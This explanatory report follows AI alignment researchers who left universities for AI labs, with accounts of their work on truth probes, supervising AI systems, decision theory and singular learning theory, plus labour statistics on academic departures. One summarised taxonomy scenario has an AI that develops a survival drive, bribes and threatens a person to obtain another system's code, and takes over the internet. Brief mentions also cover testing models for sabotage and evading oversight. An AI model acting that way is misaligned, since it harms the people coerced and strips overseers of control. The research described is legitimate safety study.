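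The proof starts with any property of a question, such as having an even number of words. If the question has the property, the probe gives 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No". Otherwise, it gives 0 to "Yes" and 1 to "No". The two numbers always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so both terms are zero and no probe can do better. The researchers also proved that, under a slightly corrected version of the formula, reversing an existing probe's answers to any chosen questions doesn't change its score.

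These theorems show that bad probes with perfect scores exist, but training might still tend to find the good ones. Farquhar and colleagues tested this, mainly on DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. When they randomly added the word "Banana" or "Shed" to film reviews, the probes' accuracy on whether a review was positive fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and many of the probes detected the added word perfectly. When the text included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes reported her opinion of the film instead of the reviewer's. In a third experiment, the prompt explained that Alice dislikes capitalism and always gives wrong answers about companies. Almost half of the probes then gave the wrong answer about companies too, even though Alice had not yet said anything about the text.

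Farquhar and his co-authors admit that the result of the experiment with Alice's stated opinion could have another explanation. The probe may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end matched the one in her opinion. Either way, it did not find the right answer about the film.

The consistency term also turned out to contribute little. Principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the direction in which data varies most, ignores consistency. Yet when it was applied to the differences between the paired activations, it agreed with CCS much more often than an unrelated method would. In the Berkeley paper's own results, it scored 70.1% against 71.2% for CCS. Most of the success seems to come from comparing two texts that are almost identical except that one is true.

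Burns had already considered that a probe might find someone else's beliefs. He proposed listing every feature of a model that behaves like truth and then picking out the model's own view. This would be practical if there were only a few such features, such as what is true and what a typical person would say. Farquhar and his co-authors expect a great many, because a model has to keep track of what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe in order to predict text from the internet. They also expect new consistency tests to fail, because the beliefs of these groups and people are usually consistent too.

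The critique shows that consistency alone does not identify truth. CCS can still work when truth is the most prominent difference between the two texts, but someone who does not know the answers cannot check whether it is.

### Burns at OpenAI and Anthropic

By the time the critique appeared, Burns was at OpenAI. A biography published with *Weak to Strong Generalization* (2024), a talk he gave with his colleague Pavel Izmailov, describes Burns as a former "PhD student at Berkeley" but says that Izmailov defended a thesis in 2023. This suggests that Burns left early, although the host introduced him as having done his PhD there. His website gives no reason for the move. As a student, he had complained that much theoretical alignment work was ungrounded or intractable, and that much experimental work would not apply to systems more capable than people. OpenAI let him run experiments aimed at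 such systems, which may have been part of the attraction.

At OpenAI he joined the new Superalignment team, and Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) released *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* as its first major paper. They wanted to know how people could supervise an AI system more capable than themselves. No such system was available, so they used a weak model in place of human supervisors. They trained it on correct answers, used its imperfect answers to train a strong model, and compared the result with the same strong model trained on correct answers.

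They measure the share of the performance gap between the weak and strong models that the strong model recovers. In an example from the talk, a model at the level of GPT-2 is right about 62% of the time, and GPT-4, trained on correct answers, is right about 90% of the time. If GPT-4 learns from the weaker model and reaches 76%, it has recovered half of the 28-point gap. It would recover nothing if it copied the weaker model's mistakes.

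On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap, and nearly 80% after the researchers changed the training so that it could keep its own answer when it was confident that the supervisor was wrong. The strong model recovered much less when predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, and the change did not help. This was a serious weakness because companies use such predictions to train their assistants.

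Burns and colleagues present their set-up as a general way to study problems like ARC's, because the supervisor is supposed to bring out what the strong model already represents. They also give two reasons why the real problem may be harder. A small model's mistakes may be hard for GPT-4 to imitate, whereas human mistakes will appear throughout the training data of future systems. GPT-4's training data also included many human answers at the level the researchers were trying to bring out, and no such examples exist for superhuman answers.

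A university could not have run all of these experiments, which used unreleased models from the GPT-4 family that differed in training computation by a factor of about ten million. But although Burns had moved to a company, others could still build on this part of his work, because the method works with any pair of models and OpenAI released code for it. ICML accepted the paper for its 2024 conference, and theorists then studied the method. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves limits on how far the strong model can improve, which depend on the weak model's accuracy and how well its confidence matches that accuracy. The strong model can also lose its advantage if it trains too long on the weak model's answers.

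His stay at OpenAI was short. Fortune (2024) named Burns among the safety researchers who had left by August 2024, along with two of his co-authors, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu. Leike and his co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, who were also co-authors, had left in May.

Burns joined Leike at Anthropic and returned to work on training models without human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that has a model label a whole set of examples itself. The method starts with about eight randomly labeled examples, then repeatedly picks an example and has the model predict its label from the others. A set of labels scores well if the model can easily predict each label from the rest and no two labels contradict each other, for example by marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. The method usually keeps only changes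 that raise the score.

Models trained on these labels did as well as models trained on correct ones at spotting common misconceptions and checking mathematics. They did better than models trained on ordinary human labels at judging which of two answers was more helpful and harmless. Wen and colleagues at first suspected the results were too good to be true, so they repeated the experiment with the correct labels removed from the file, and one of them replicated it independently with different code. They also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it matched a version trained on the company's human labels, but it was worse at mathematics and coding.

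The method did no better than guessing when the researchers secretly preferred poems that mentioned the sun, because the model had no reason to connect the sun with good poetry. The DeepMind group had found the same limitation in CCS, which also can only bring out a concept that is already prominent in the model. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work when they do. It treats a preference for coherent answers as a preference for simple explanations, where the trained model determines what counts as simple. ARC's tampered camera remains a hard case, because "what a person would believe" is also a simple and coherent explanation.

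### Research after Burns left Berkeley

The question originally came from a nonprofit, and academics kept working on it after Burns left his university. Two of his co-authors on the Anthropic paper were at New York University and George Washington University.

The most detailed academic study of his probe is *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, by Schouten and Bloem (2025) of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. They trained probes with only one of the formula's two terms to see what each does, using five datasets where CCS normally works well. Average accuracy was between 81% and 100% with the confidence term alone, and between 60% and 70% with the consistency term alone. This was surprising because the consistency term is the one that expresses the logic of truth and negation.

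Schouten and Bloem traced it to directions in which the activations barely change from one text to the next. A probe that uses such a direction gives every statement a probability close to 0.5, so the probabilities for "Yes" and "No" add up to about 1 whatever the statements say. The confidence term pushes the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot, and in well-made pairs truth is often one of these. They therefore measured consistency relative to the amount of variation. Their version has an exact solution, so its results no longer depend on random starting values, which had changed the accuracy of CCS considerably on some datasets. Its accuracy is otherwise similar. The study explains why a simple method did almost as well as CCS in the earlier experiments, and it needed only a freely available model with seven billion parameters.

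Other researchers have built tools for the same problem. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes the nonprofit research group's project on ARC's question. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) introduced models trained to make mistakes in certain contexts, so that researchers can test whether a probe still finds the right answer. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) extends CCS to measure how robust the knowledge it finds is. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that the direction separating true from false sentences becomes more consistent as models become more capable, which is encouraging for the approach.

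Some later work, however, has moved away from ARC's original concern. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) uses CCS only for comparison and trains its own probes on correct answers. This approach makes sense for catching errors people can check, but it doesn't help when nobody knows the answer.

According to a SCAI conference biography, Burns's advisor, Jacob Steinhardt, is still an associate professor at Berkeley, and since October 2024 he has also run Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab that he co-founded. Burns may be the university's more lasting loss. He had published at major conferences before he left, and he might have become a professor whose students worked on the questions his paper left open.

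## Career records of professors who resigned or took leave

Collin Burns might eventually have become an advisor if he had stayed at Berkeley. The ten people in this section already held university posts when they moved, so universities could lose teachers and advisors immediately. How much a university loses depends on whether the professor resigned, took leave or kept both jobs, and news reports are often unclear about which.

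All ten professors are well known, and several discussed their plans in public. Professors who moved quietly or turned down an offer are missing, so these records cannot show how common each arrangement is.

### Tsimerman's leave from Toronto

Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, won a Fields Medal on 23 July 2026. The medal goes to a few mathematicians under 40 every four years. He is the first winner based at a Canadian institution, according to the University of Toronto's *‘Nobel Prize of mathematics’* (2026). Minutes after the ceremony, he told a press conference that he was about to join OpenAI's safety division.

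Reports disagreed about whether Jacob Tsimerman was giving up his professorship. *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* (2026) says he is "leaving the university", but it links to a Toronto Star article whose headline says he is taking a leave. *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI* (Cohen, Wall Street Journal, 2026) and *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, Washington Post, 2026) also describe a leave. Tsimerman therefore still has a post to return to, although none of these reports says how long the leave lasts.

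He told the Toronto Star that no question today matters more than AI safety, and that he could do the most about it at a machine-learning lab. He also doubted that his old job would last. In Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), he predicted that within two years AI would be better at mathematics than mathematicians.

That prediction had already changed how Tsimerman advised students. Quanta Magazine reports that he had stopped taking graduate students because he feared that a conventional project would prepare them for a career that might no longer exist. Cohen writes that Tsimerman turned away only students who were not engaging with AI. Cohen's version fits better with Tsimerman's comment to Quanta that he didn't know what to do with a mathematics student who was "not very AI motivated".

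OpenAI's offer therefore caused only part of the loss in advising. Toronto would have had fewer places for number theory students even if he had stayed. But he might well have agreed to supervise a student who wanted to apply mathematics to AI safety, and that student now has to look elsewhere. Neither article reports who is supervising his existing students.

Less than two months after the announcement, Tsimerman co-founded a nonprofit, the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), and became its scientific director. MAISI has an initial US$10 million from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, according to *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026). It plans to bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work with people who build advanced models. It is unclear whether Tsimerman also still works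 at OpenAI.

Like a mathematics department, MAISI will hold seminars, working groups and guest lectures, and its first full research semester starts in January 2027, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*. When necessary, it will skip peer review and publish results as lecture notes or blog posts, because Tsimerman thinks there is little time. Its effect on universities will depend mostly on what its visitors do afterwards. If 30 professors come and five return home to supervise theses on AI safety, universities will have gained more advisors in the subject than Toronto lost, but if those five stay in California, the institute will have made the shortage worse.

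Tsimerman hopes that mathematicians can explain how systems of AI agents behave and prove that these systems will not act in unintended ways. He would also like to know how to look at the numbers inside a neural network and work out what it has learned. This overlaps with ARC's research. SLMath, a mathematics institute in Berkeley, lists a winter school on "mechanistic estimation" for neural networks organised by Tsimerman, Jacob Hilton of ARC, and Andrew Critch, who co-wrote the logical induction paper and is now at MAISI.

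Mechanistic estimation means working out how a network behaves on average from its internal structure, rather than just running it on many inputs. Suppose one input in a million makes a system fail catastrophically. Someone who tries 10,000 random inputs has a 99% chance of seeing no failure, so this test would probably not distinguish the system from a perfectly safe one. An estimate based on the network's weights could in principle reveal the difference. ARC is trying to build the theory for this through its work on heuristic estimators.

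### A taxonomy of ways AI could kill everyone

Tsimerman's best-known work on AI risk so far, *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), contains no theorems. It responds to people who ask how AI might cause human extinction. It sorts the possibilities by who, if anyone, intends to kill: nobody, a state, an institution such as a company, a small group of individuals, or the AI itself. An event that fits more than one category goes in the first that matches.

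Each category has a story. In the unintentional case, robots gain legal rights, then most of the jobs and votes. Farmland becomes more valuable for solar panels than for food, and people starve although nobody meant to harm them. In the second story, states program their drone fleets to retaliate whenever a rival crosses a line. Leaders tighten the rules to look tough, one automatic response triggers the next, and the fighting continues after most people have died.

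The third story begins with a robotics company that shoots down foreign spy drones and counterattacks without permission. Its government tries to control it, other companies take up arms against their governments, and one of them releases a pathogen after vaccinating its staff. In the fourth, terrorists rehearse an attack in realistic simulations until they have removed every point of failure. In the last, an AI system that produces social media content develops a drive to survive. It bribes and intimidates an employee of another company into handing over the code of a more general system. The two systems take control of the internet and later decide that they no longer need people.

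An attack can count as intentional even if the attacker meant to kill only some of the victims. Critch and Tsimerman borrow this rule from the law of homicide, where someone who intends one murder and kills a crowd in the process has committed mass murder. They therefore classify their drone war under states, although no government wanted everyone dead.

The five categories are exhaustive only because of how Critch and Tsimerman define them. They give no probabilities, and they deliberately leave out solutions, which they think involve political choices about who should hold the power to prevent such events. The taxonomy does show how much lies outside alignment theory. A method that made AI systems do exactly what their owners wanted would help with the last story, but it would also make AI more reliable for the terrorists in the fourth.

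### Levinstein and functional decision theory

Ben Levinstein was an associate professor of philosophy at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, where he worked on decision theory, epistemology and the philosophy of AI. He first took leave to work at Anthropic. He then decided to leave Illinois in autumn 2026 and stay at the company, according to *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)*, a post on the academic philosophy blog Leiter Reports. The post gives no reason and does not mention his students. Under the Illinois rule for former tenured professors, he could still serve on doctoral committees for a time.

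The blogger wondered whether a tenured philosopher had ever left for an AI company. Readers suggested Lisa Miracchi Titus, who gave up tenure at the University of Denver for Meta, and Joshua Cohen, who went from Stanford to Apple's internal university. Such moves are evidently rare enough to surprise people who follow the philosophy profession closely.

Levinstein and Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, had written "Cheating Death in Damascus," a paper about one of MIRI's main ideas. They circulated it in 2017, and the *Journal of Philosophy* published it in 2020. The title comes from an old story in which a man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him the next day. He flees to Aleppo and finds Death waiting there, because Death's appointment book was based on a correct prediction of where he would go.

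Suppose Death's predictions are right 99% of the time, survival is worth $1,000,000 to the man, and the journey costs $1,000. Whether he stays or flees, he has a 1% chance of surviving. Staying is therefore worth $10,000 on average and fleeing is worth $9,000, so he should stay.

Causal decision theory, one of the two leading theories of rational choice, has trouble reaching this answer. An agent who follows it considers only what an action can cause, and the man can't change what is already in the appointment book. If he expects to stay, he should think Death is probably in Damascus, so fleeing seems worth almost a million dollars. But once he decides to flee, he should think Death is probably in Aleppo, so staying looks better. He may keep changing his mind forever, or stop when he is indifferent and perhaps pay for a useless journey.

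Evidential decision theory, the main rival, handles this case well. Its followers choose the action that would be the best news about the outcome, and fleeing is no better news than staying. They do badly in another of the paper's examples, in which a homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest blackmailer who knows the truth and can predict her response sends her a letter demanding $1,000. The blackmailer explains that the letter was sent only because either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will refuse.

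Once she has the letter, paying would mean that the house is sound, so a follower of evidential decision theory pays. But her payment doesn't affect the termites. If one house in a hundred has them, someone who always refuses such letters loses $10,000 on average. Someone who always pays loses the same amount to termites and another $990 to the blackmailer, who writes to her whenever the house is sound.

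Levinstein and Soares propose functional decision theory, under which an agent treats a choice as the output of a decision procedure that may run in more than one place. To predict the man's choice, Death must have worked out what the man's procedure would produce. When the man imagines fleeing, he should also imagine that Death predicted it, so he stays in Damascus. When the homeowner imagines refusing, she should also imagine that the blackmailer predicted it. The termites do not depend on her procedure, so the probability of termites stays the same, and she refuses.

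This matters more for AI systems than for people, because a developer can run thousands of copies of a system or inspect its code to predict what it will do. But the theory has a large gap. Its followers have to ask what would happen if a mathematical function gave a different output from the one it does, which is like asking what would follow if 7 were even. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that a complete version of the theory would need an account of such questions, which nobody had.

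A philosophy journal rejected a similar paper, "Functional Decision Theory" by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, after more than one round of review. One referee, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, published his report on his blog in 2018 to explain why the idea was struggling to win over academic philosophers. He found the theory underspecified and offered a counterexample. A man is deciding whether to have children, knows that having them would make his life miserable, and believes that his father used the same decision procedure in the same situation. If the procedure's output were "no", he would probably not exist. Functional decision theory therefore seems to recommend having children, although he already exists and his choice cannot undo that.

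The two papers differ in more than their authors, so their different outcomes do not prove that having an academic co-author helped. But Levinstein knew the literature that a philosophy journal's referees would expect a paper to address. Few other people could have brought that knowledge to MIRI's decision theory, and the nonprofit side also had fewer people after the MIRI team left in 2024.

He had also worked on the question that Burns took up at Berkeley. In a 2023 paper, "Still No Lie Detector for Language Models", Levinstein and the philosopher Daniel Herrmann tested probes, including Burns's, that were supposed to detect whether a model believed a sentence. They found that probes could do well on one set of sentences and fail on simple negations of them. Levinstein wrote the paper while in a philosophy department, and the philosophy journal *Philosophical Studies* published it. At Anthropic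 he has far better access to models, but cannot admit doctoral students.

### Bowman's group at New York University

Samuel Bowman, an associate professor at New York University (NYU) with a background in computational linguistics, redirected much of his research towards alignment in 2022. This change led to the NYU Alignment Research Group, which he was leading when he went to Anthropic for a sabbatical that same year. He stayed on leave when the sabbatical ended and later led a safety research team at Anthropic.

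The group's best-known alignment work tested a theoretical proposal from OpenAI. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei suggested that people could supervise a more capable AI system by having two copies of it debate each other. Each copy points out the other's errors, and a person with limited time judges the result. This works only if lies are harder to defend than to expose. The three supported their proposal with an analogy from complexity theory, in which a judge who can only check short arguments can solve far harder problems by listening to two perfect opponents than by working alone. The judge needs to follow only one line of the argument to its end, because each debater has already challenged the other's weakest step.

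"Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts", a 2023 paper by Julian Michael, Bowman and others at NYU, tested debate with human debaters. Judges had to answer difficult questions about stories they had not read. Two debaters who could see the story argued for different answers and quoted passages as evidence. Judges got 84% of the questions right, compared with 74% when they talked to a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The result supports using debate to supervise AI, but skilled people debating short stories are very different from AI systems that know much more than their judge.

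The group also made GPQA, a test of 448 science questions that are hard to answer with a search engine. Experts in the relevant field got 65% right, while skilled people from other fields got 34%, even with web access and more than half an hour spent on each question. Bowman and his co-authors made the test so that researchers could study how non-experts might supervise an AI system that knows more than they do. The best models have since scored higher than the experts, so supervisors now face that problem in practice.

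Both papers appeared in November 2023, more than a year after Bowman started at Anthropic. The group could evidently keep working without its professor on campus, at least while experienced researchers were there to run projects. But most of them were on fixed-term posts and soon moved on. Michael went to the AI company Scale, and David Rein, the lead author of GPQA, went to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Shi Feng, a postdoc in the group, became an assistant professor at George Washington University. It is unclear whether the group still formally exists.

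Feng can now supervise students himself. Feng and He He, a professor who remained at NYU, were among the university co-authors on Burns's 2025 paper about training models without human labels. Bowman's departure left NYU without the head of its alignment group, but at least one professor there still works on the subject, and a former member of the group trains students elsewhere. It is harder to compare this with what Bowman would have done had he stayed. He had moved into alignment only shortly before he left, and he might have admitted several doctoral students every year or two.

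### Murfet and singular learning theory

Of the four, Daniel Murfet had the background closest to pure mathematics. He worked on algebraic geometry and logic at the University of Melbourne, then moved to Timaeus, the nonprofit that applies singular learning theory to alignment, and became its director of research.

The theory, developed by the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe, starts from the fact that many different settings of a neural network's weights can produce the same behaviour. For example, a tiny model with two weights, *a* and *b*, might multiply its input by *ab*. If the right output is always zero, the model is perfect whenever either weight is zero, so its perfect settings form a cross. If its error is *a²b²* and both weights lie between −1 and 1, the area of acceptable settings shrinks by a factor of about six when the permitted error falls from 0.01 to 0.0001. For a model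 with error *a² + b²*, which has a single perfect setting, the area shrinks by a factor of 100.

A number called the learning coefficient, λ, measures how fast this area shrinks. It is 1/2 for the cross and 1 for the single point. Watanabe showed that a learner who weighs every setting by how well it fits *n* examples will, roughly speaking, favour the kind of solution with the smallest value of

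n × (average error) + λ × log n

Suppose one solution has an average error of 0.01 and λ = 5, while another has no error and λ = 20. The first has the lower total until there are about 14,000 examples. After that the second does, because the error term grows much faster than the logarithm. A model can therefore switch quite suddenly from a simple approximate solution to a complicated exact one.

Alignment researchers care about this because two solutions can behave identically during training and very differently afterwards. Singular learning theory could help explain which of them training will find. It also gives researchers a quantity to measure, the learning coefficient. Timaeus and its collaborators have estimated it for small language models during training, and found stages in which it changes together with the model's abilities. In principle, developers could use a change in the coefficient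 as a warning that a model had reorganised internally, even if its answers looked the same. They could not tell from it whether the new solution was one they wanted. The theory also describes idealised learners, which the usual training methods only partly resemble.

Before Murfet left, Melbourne was a good example of how universities train researchers for the field. His students Liam Carroll and Matthew Farrugia-Roberts wrote master's theses there on singular networks in 2021 and 2022, and Farrugia-Roberts went on to a doctorate at Oxford. Nonprofits that hire such graduates rely on university staff to have supervised their theses.

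Murfet has continued to work with universities. He, the statistician Susan Wei and the mathematician Geordie Williamson organised a six-week program at the University of Sydney in November and December 2025. The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's announcement, *Mathematical Science of AI Safety*, says that many mathematicians want to contribute to the field. Visitors to such a program can learn the theory and take it home, as MAISI hopes its own visitors will. Toronto is also adding people as Tsimerman leaves. The Fields Institute's *Centre for Mathematical AI* invites applications for two-year postdoctoral posts in mathematics for AI safety. A postdoc in one of these posts cannot replace a professor who might have advised students for another 25 years, but some may become professors.

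### Professors who kept both jobs or came back

Professors who move to a lab often keep their university posts, as six other cases show. The table gives their latest publicly known arrangements, some of which may have changed.

| Professor | University | Other employer | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Tsimerman | Toronto | OpenAI, MAISI | On leave since 2026 |
| Ben Levinstein | Illinois | Anthropic | Leave, then departure in 2026 |
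| Samuel Bowman | New York University | Anthropic | Sabbatical in 2022, then long leave |
| Daniel Murfet | Melbourne | Timaeus | Left for the nonprofit |
| Roger Grosse | Toronto | Anthropic | Kept his professorship |
| David Duvenaud | Toronto | Anthropic | Returned in 2024 |
| Anca Dragan | Berkeley | Google DeepMind | Kept her professorship |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Berkeley | Transluce | Holds both posts |
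| Boaz Barak | Harvard | OpenAI | Leave in 2024, then both posts |
| Scott Aaronson | Texas | OpenAI | Returned in 2024 after two years |

Leave also seems to be common outside alignment. Tiku names three economists whom Google and Anthropic hired in 2026 to study AI's effect on jobs, and all three were on leave from their universities. Professors have reason to prefer leave because it lets them try a company without giving up tenure. But leave can be the first step towards resignation, as in Levinstein's case, or last for years, as in Bowman's. During a long leave the department may be unable to fill the post, which can harm a group more than a prompt resignation would.

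When a professor keeps both jobs, the effects vary from student to student. Roger Grosse worked at Anthropic while he was a professor at Toronto, and his doctoral students Juhan Bae and Cem Anil joined him as lead authors of a 2023 Anthropic paper. It estimated which training examples had most influenced the answers of language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Few students could have run experiments on that scale at a university. A student who wanted to prove theorems would have gained less from the connection and might have missed the advisor's time more.

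Anca Dragan, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, began leading safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind around the start of 2024 while remaining a Berkeley professor. Her Berkeley colleague Jacob Steinhardt, who advised Burns, also runs an organisation. Both are still listed as faculty, but they probably have less time for students than before.

Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist at Harvard, joined OpenAI while on leave in 2024. In autumn 2025 he taught a Harvard course on AI safety while still working for the company. He had previously been known for work in cryptography and complexity theory rather than alignment, so his job at OpenAI seems to have added to what Harvard taught.

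Two of the professors returned to their universities. David Duvenaud led a team at Anthropic that tested whether models could sabotage their developers' decisions or evade oversight, and returned to Toronto in 2024. He then helped write "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), which argues that people could slowly lose control of the economy, culture and politics even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. Critch and Tsimerman list it among the main earlier works on catastrophic risk. A company might have let him write the paper, but its subject has little to do with testing the company's next model.

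Scott Aaronson of the University of Texas at Austin joined OpenAI in 2022 for what he expected to be one year and stayed for two. His main project was a hidden watermark for text written by a language model. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Aaronson's method uses a secret key to give each word a random-looking number between 0 and 1, raises that number to the power of 1 divided by the word's probability, and picks the word with the highest result. Each word is still chosen with the probability the model gave it. When two words are equally likely, however, the method picks the one with the larger number, which averages two-thirds, compared with one-half in ordinary text. Anyone with the key can detect this difference over several hundred words.

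The method addresses misuse by people more than the goals of AI systems, and Aaronson has said that he found it hard to turn alignment into well-defined mathematical problems. He described the method in a public lecture at Texas in 2022, while on leave, and other theorists developed related schemes with formal proofs. After his return, he received a three-year grant from Coefficient Giving to build an alignment group at Texas. He had made his name in quantum computing and had no such group before he went to OpenAI, so his leave eventually gave the university an advisor in alignment.

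## Labour statistics on AI researchers who leave universities

Scott Aaronson returned to his university after two years at OpenAI and Samuel Bowman stayed at Anthropic, but individual careers cannot show which outcome is more common. Labour statistics are better evidence because they include people whom nobody interviewed. The most detailed study follows 42,000 AI researchers in the United States. Neither it nor the smaller studies separate alignment researchers from other AI researchers, so the figures describe the job market that alignment theorists face, but the theorists may behave differently from other researchers.

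### Linking papers to payrolls

Earlier studies mostly followed researchers through the affiliations on their papers. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, collected 786,118 AI papers published between 2000 and 2020 and sorted the authors' employers into industry and non-industry. A researcher who listed a university on one paper and Google on a later one counted as having moved. Researchers who join a company and never publish again disappear from this kind of data, though they matter a great deal to the question of whether open research has suffered.

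Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked papers to US employment records for 2001 to 2021. They took authors' names and institutions from Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database of publications. Papers don't give an author's date of birth or home address, so the economists searched government records for everyone of that name living within 50 miles of the institution. This often produced several candidates, so they checked which one the institution had employed within two years of the paper's publication. If 40 people called J. Chen live near Berkeley, but only one was on the university's payroll around the time of the paper, that person is almost certainly the author. The economists can then follow that person's jobs and earnings from then on, whether or not they publish again.

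The method matched 63% of the author-paper pairs to employment records. It misses people who live far from their institution. It also misses some doctoral students, because the records come from unemployment insurance, which doesn't cover some stipends.

Akcigit and colleagues count people as AI researchers if they have published most in one of seven fields, including machine learning, computer vision and mathematical optimisation. A philosopher such as Ben Levinstein would probably not qualify. They define academia as colleges, universities and a few kinds of professional school, and industry as every other employer, so a researcher who leaves Berkeley for MIRI is recorded the same way as one who leaves for Google or a hospital. The data exclude moves abroad and moves between foreign employers, such as Marcus Hutter's university in Australia and DeepMind in London. The records also end in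 2021, when Anthropic, ARC and Redwood Research had only just started.

### Where AI researchers work and what they earn

The share of AI researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. The number employed by universities also grew, roughly tripling from about 3,800 around 2000 to 12,000 around 2020, but the number in industry grew faster, from about 3,500 to 22,500. Most of the universities' growth came before 2015.

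The total for universities includes doctoral students and part-time teachers as well as professors, so it could have tripled while the number of advisors grew much more slowly. The increase does rule out the simplest version of the brain drain, in which universities end up with fewer AI researchers than they started with, but they may still have fewer than if companies had hired less. Universities also continued to publish most AI papers. Industry's share of papers rose only from 27% to 32%, while its share of AI patents rose from 86% to 95%.

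The gap between industry and academic pay grew most among the highest earners. In 2001, a researcher at the 99th percentile earned about $595,000 a year in industry and $301,000 in academia, in 2015 dollars. By 2021 the figures were $1.94 million and $392,000, so the gap had grown from roughly $300,000 to $1.5 million. Among scientists in all fields, the equivalent gap grew by only 75%. The industry figures exclude unexercised stock options and gains on shares, which can be worth a lot at a successful AI company.

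The pay gap between industry and academia is much smaller for typical researchers. Between 2011 and 2021, men working on AI earned an average of $158,000 in industry and $93,000 in academia, while women earned $113,000 and $77,000. Average academic pay for AI researchers fell by 22% after inflation between 2001 and 2021, but Akcigit and colleagues think this is largely because universities employed more doctoral students and part-time teachers, who earn less than professors.

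Offers have since far exceeded these figures. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (2026) mentions a reported offer from Meta of $250 million over four years to one researcher, who had co-founded a start-up. Few theorists can expect a comparable offer. Pay may well explain why a deep learning specialist joins Google, but it is less likely to explain why a mathematician joins a small nonprofit.

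### Who leaves and who returns

The share of academic AI researchers who moved to industry each year rose from 2.2% in 2010 to 3.4% in 2021. Researchers under 40 were about six times as likely to leave as older ones. Their rate rose from 4.4% to 6.6% over the period, while the rate among those aged 40 or over rose from 0.8% to 1.1%.

Many of the younger leavers were probably doctoral students and postdocs whose contracts had ended. Universities have always trained more people than they can employ, so it is normal for graduates to take jobs at companies. But future advisors come from the same age group, and a 50% rise in its exit rate could reduce their number some years later. Senior professors, who already supervise students, rarely left.

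After 2017, young researchers increasingly moved to incumbents, which Akcigit and colleagues define as firms at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees. The annual rate of such moves rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the rate of moves to other employers stayed at 2.6%. The economists connect this with the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, because large companies had the data and computers to exploit it. Part of the increase may come from the definition, since Google was founded in 1998 and could not count as an incumbent until 2018. OpenAI and Anthropic were too young to count as incumbents, so the trend is weak evidence about moves to those labs.

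Jurowetzki and colleagues also report that deep learning researchers, and those whose papers had more citations on average, were more likely to go to industry. Moves from elite universities to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Facebook were particularly common. If the same holds in alignment, universities are losing researchers who were more influential than average, and a headcount understates the loss. Theorists who work on logic or decision theory, however, have fewer of the skills these companies were looking for and may have had fewer offers.

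About 70% of the researchers in the employment records were still in industry five years after leaving academia. At most about 30% had returned, since some of the others may have moved abroad or stopped working. These figures cover everyone who changed jobs, including new graduates with no post to return to, so a tenured professor on leave may be more likely to return than they suggest.

The share of academic AI researchers with a second job outside academia rose from 9.9% between 2001 and 2016 to 11.5% between 2017 and 2021, while the share for scientists in general hardly changed. The true numbers are higher, because the records do not include consulting fees. The trend since then is less clear. Fortune (2025) reported that before ChatGPT, many corporate labs let established academics keep at least a part-time university post and continue training graduate students. Some professors told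 the magazine this was as common as ever, while Anasse Bari of New York University thought competition for talent had made it rarer.

### What happens to their papers

Three years after moving to industry, researchers were publishing about 65% fewer papers a year than they would have if their output had followed the same trend as a comparison group's. They were also 30 percentage points less likely to publish anything in a given year. The drop in papers was about a quarter in the year of the move, when papers from the old job were still coming out, and about half the following year. Patents rose more than sixfold from a very low level, and earnings rose by 63% relative to the comparison group.

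The comparison group consists of academics who moved from one university to another. Akcigit and colleagues chose them over academics who stayed because people who change jobs may be more ambitious, or less happy, than people who do not. They compared researchers of the same age and field who moved at the same time, and excluded the year just before the move, when job hunting can disrupt work. They found no sign that the two groups' output was already diverging beforehand.

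The comparison removes any lasting difference between the groups. This matters because, two years before moving, the future industry researchers averaged 2.1 papers a year and the others 3.4. If the others continued to publish 3.4 papers a year, a fall of 65% would take an industry researcher from 2.1 papers to about 0.7. If the others published 20% more in their new posts, the same estimate would mean a fall to about 0.9.

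The comparison cannot show why someone chose industry. A researcher who is tired of writing papers may take a company job for that reason, and would have published less at another university too, even if their earlier record looks normal. Matching on age and field does not remove this selection effect, so some of the 65% may reflect a change of interests rather than an effect of the job.

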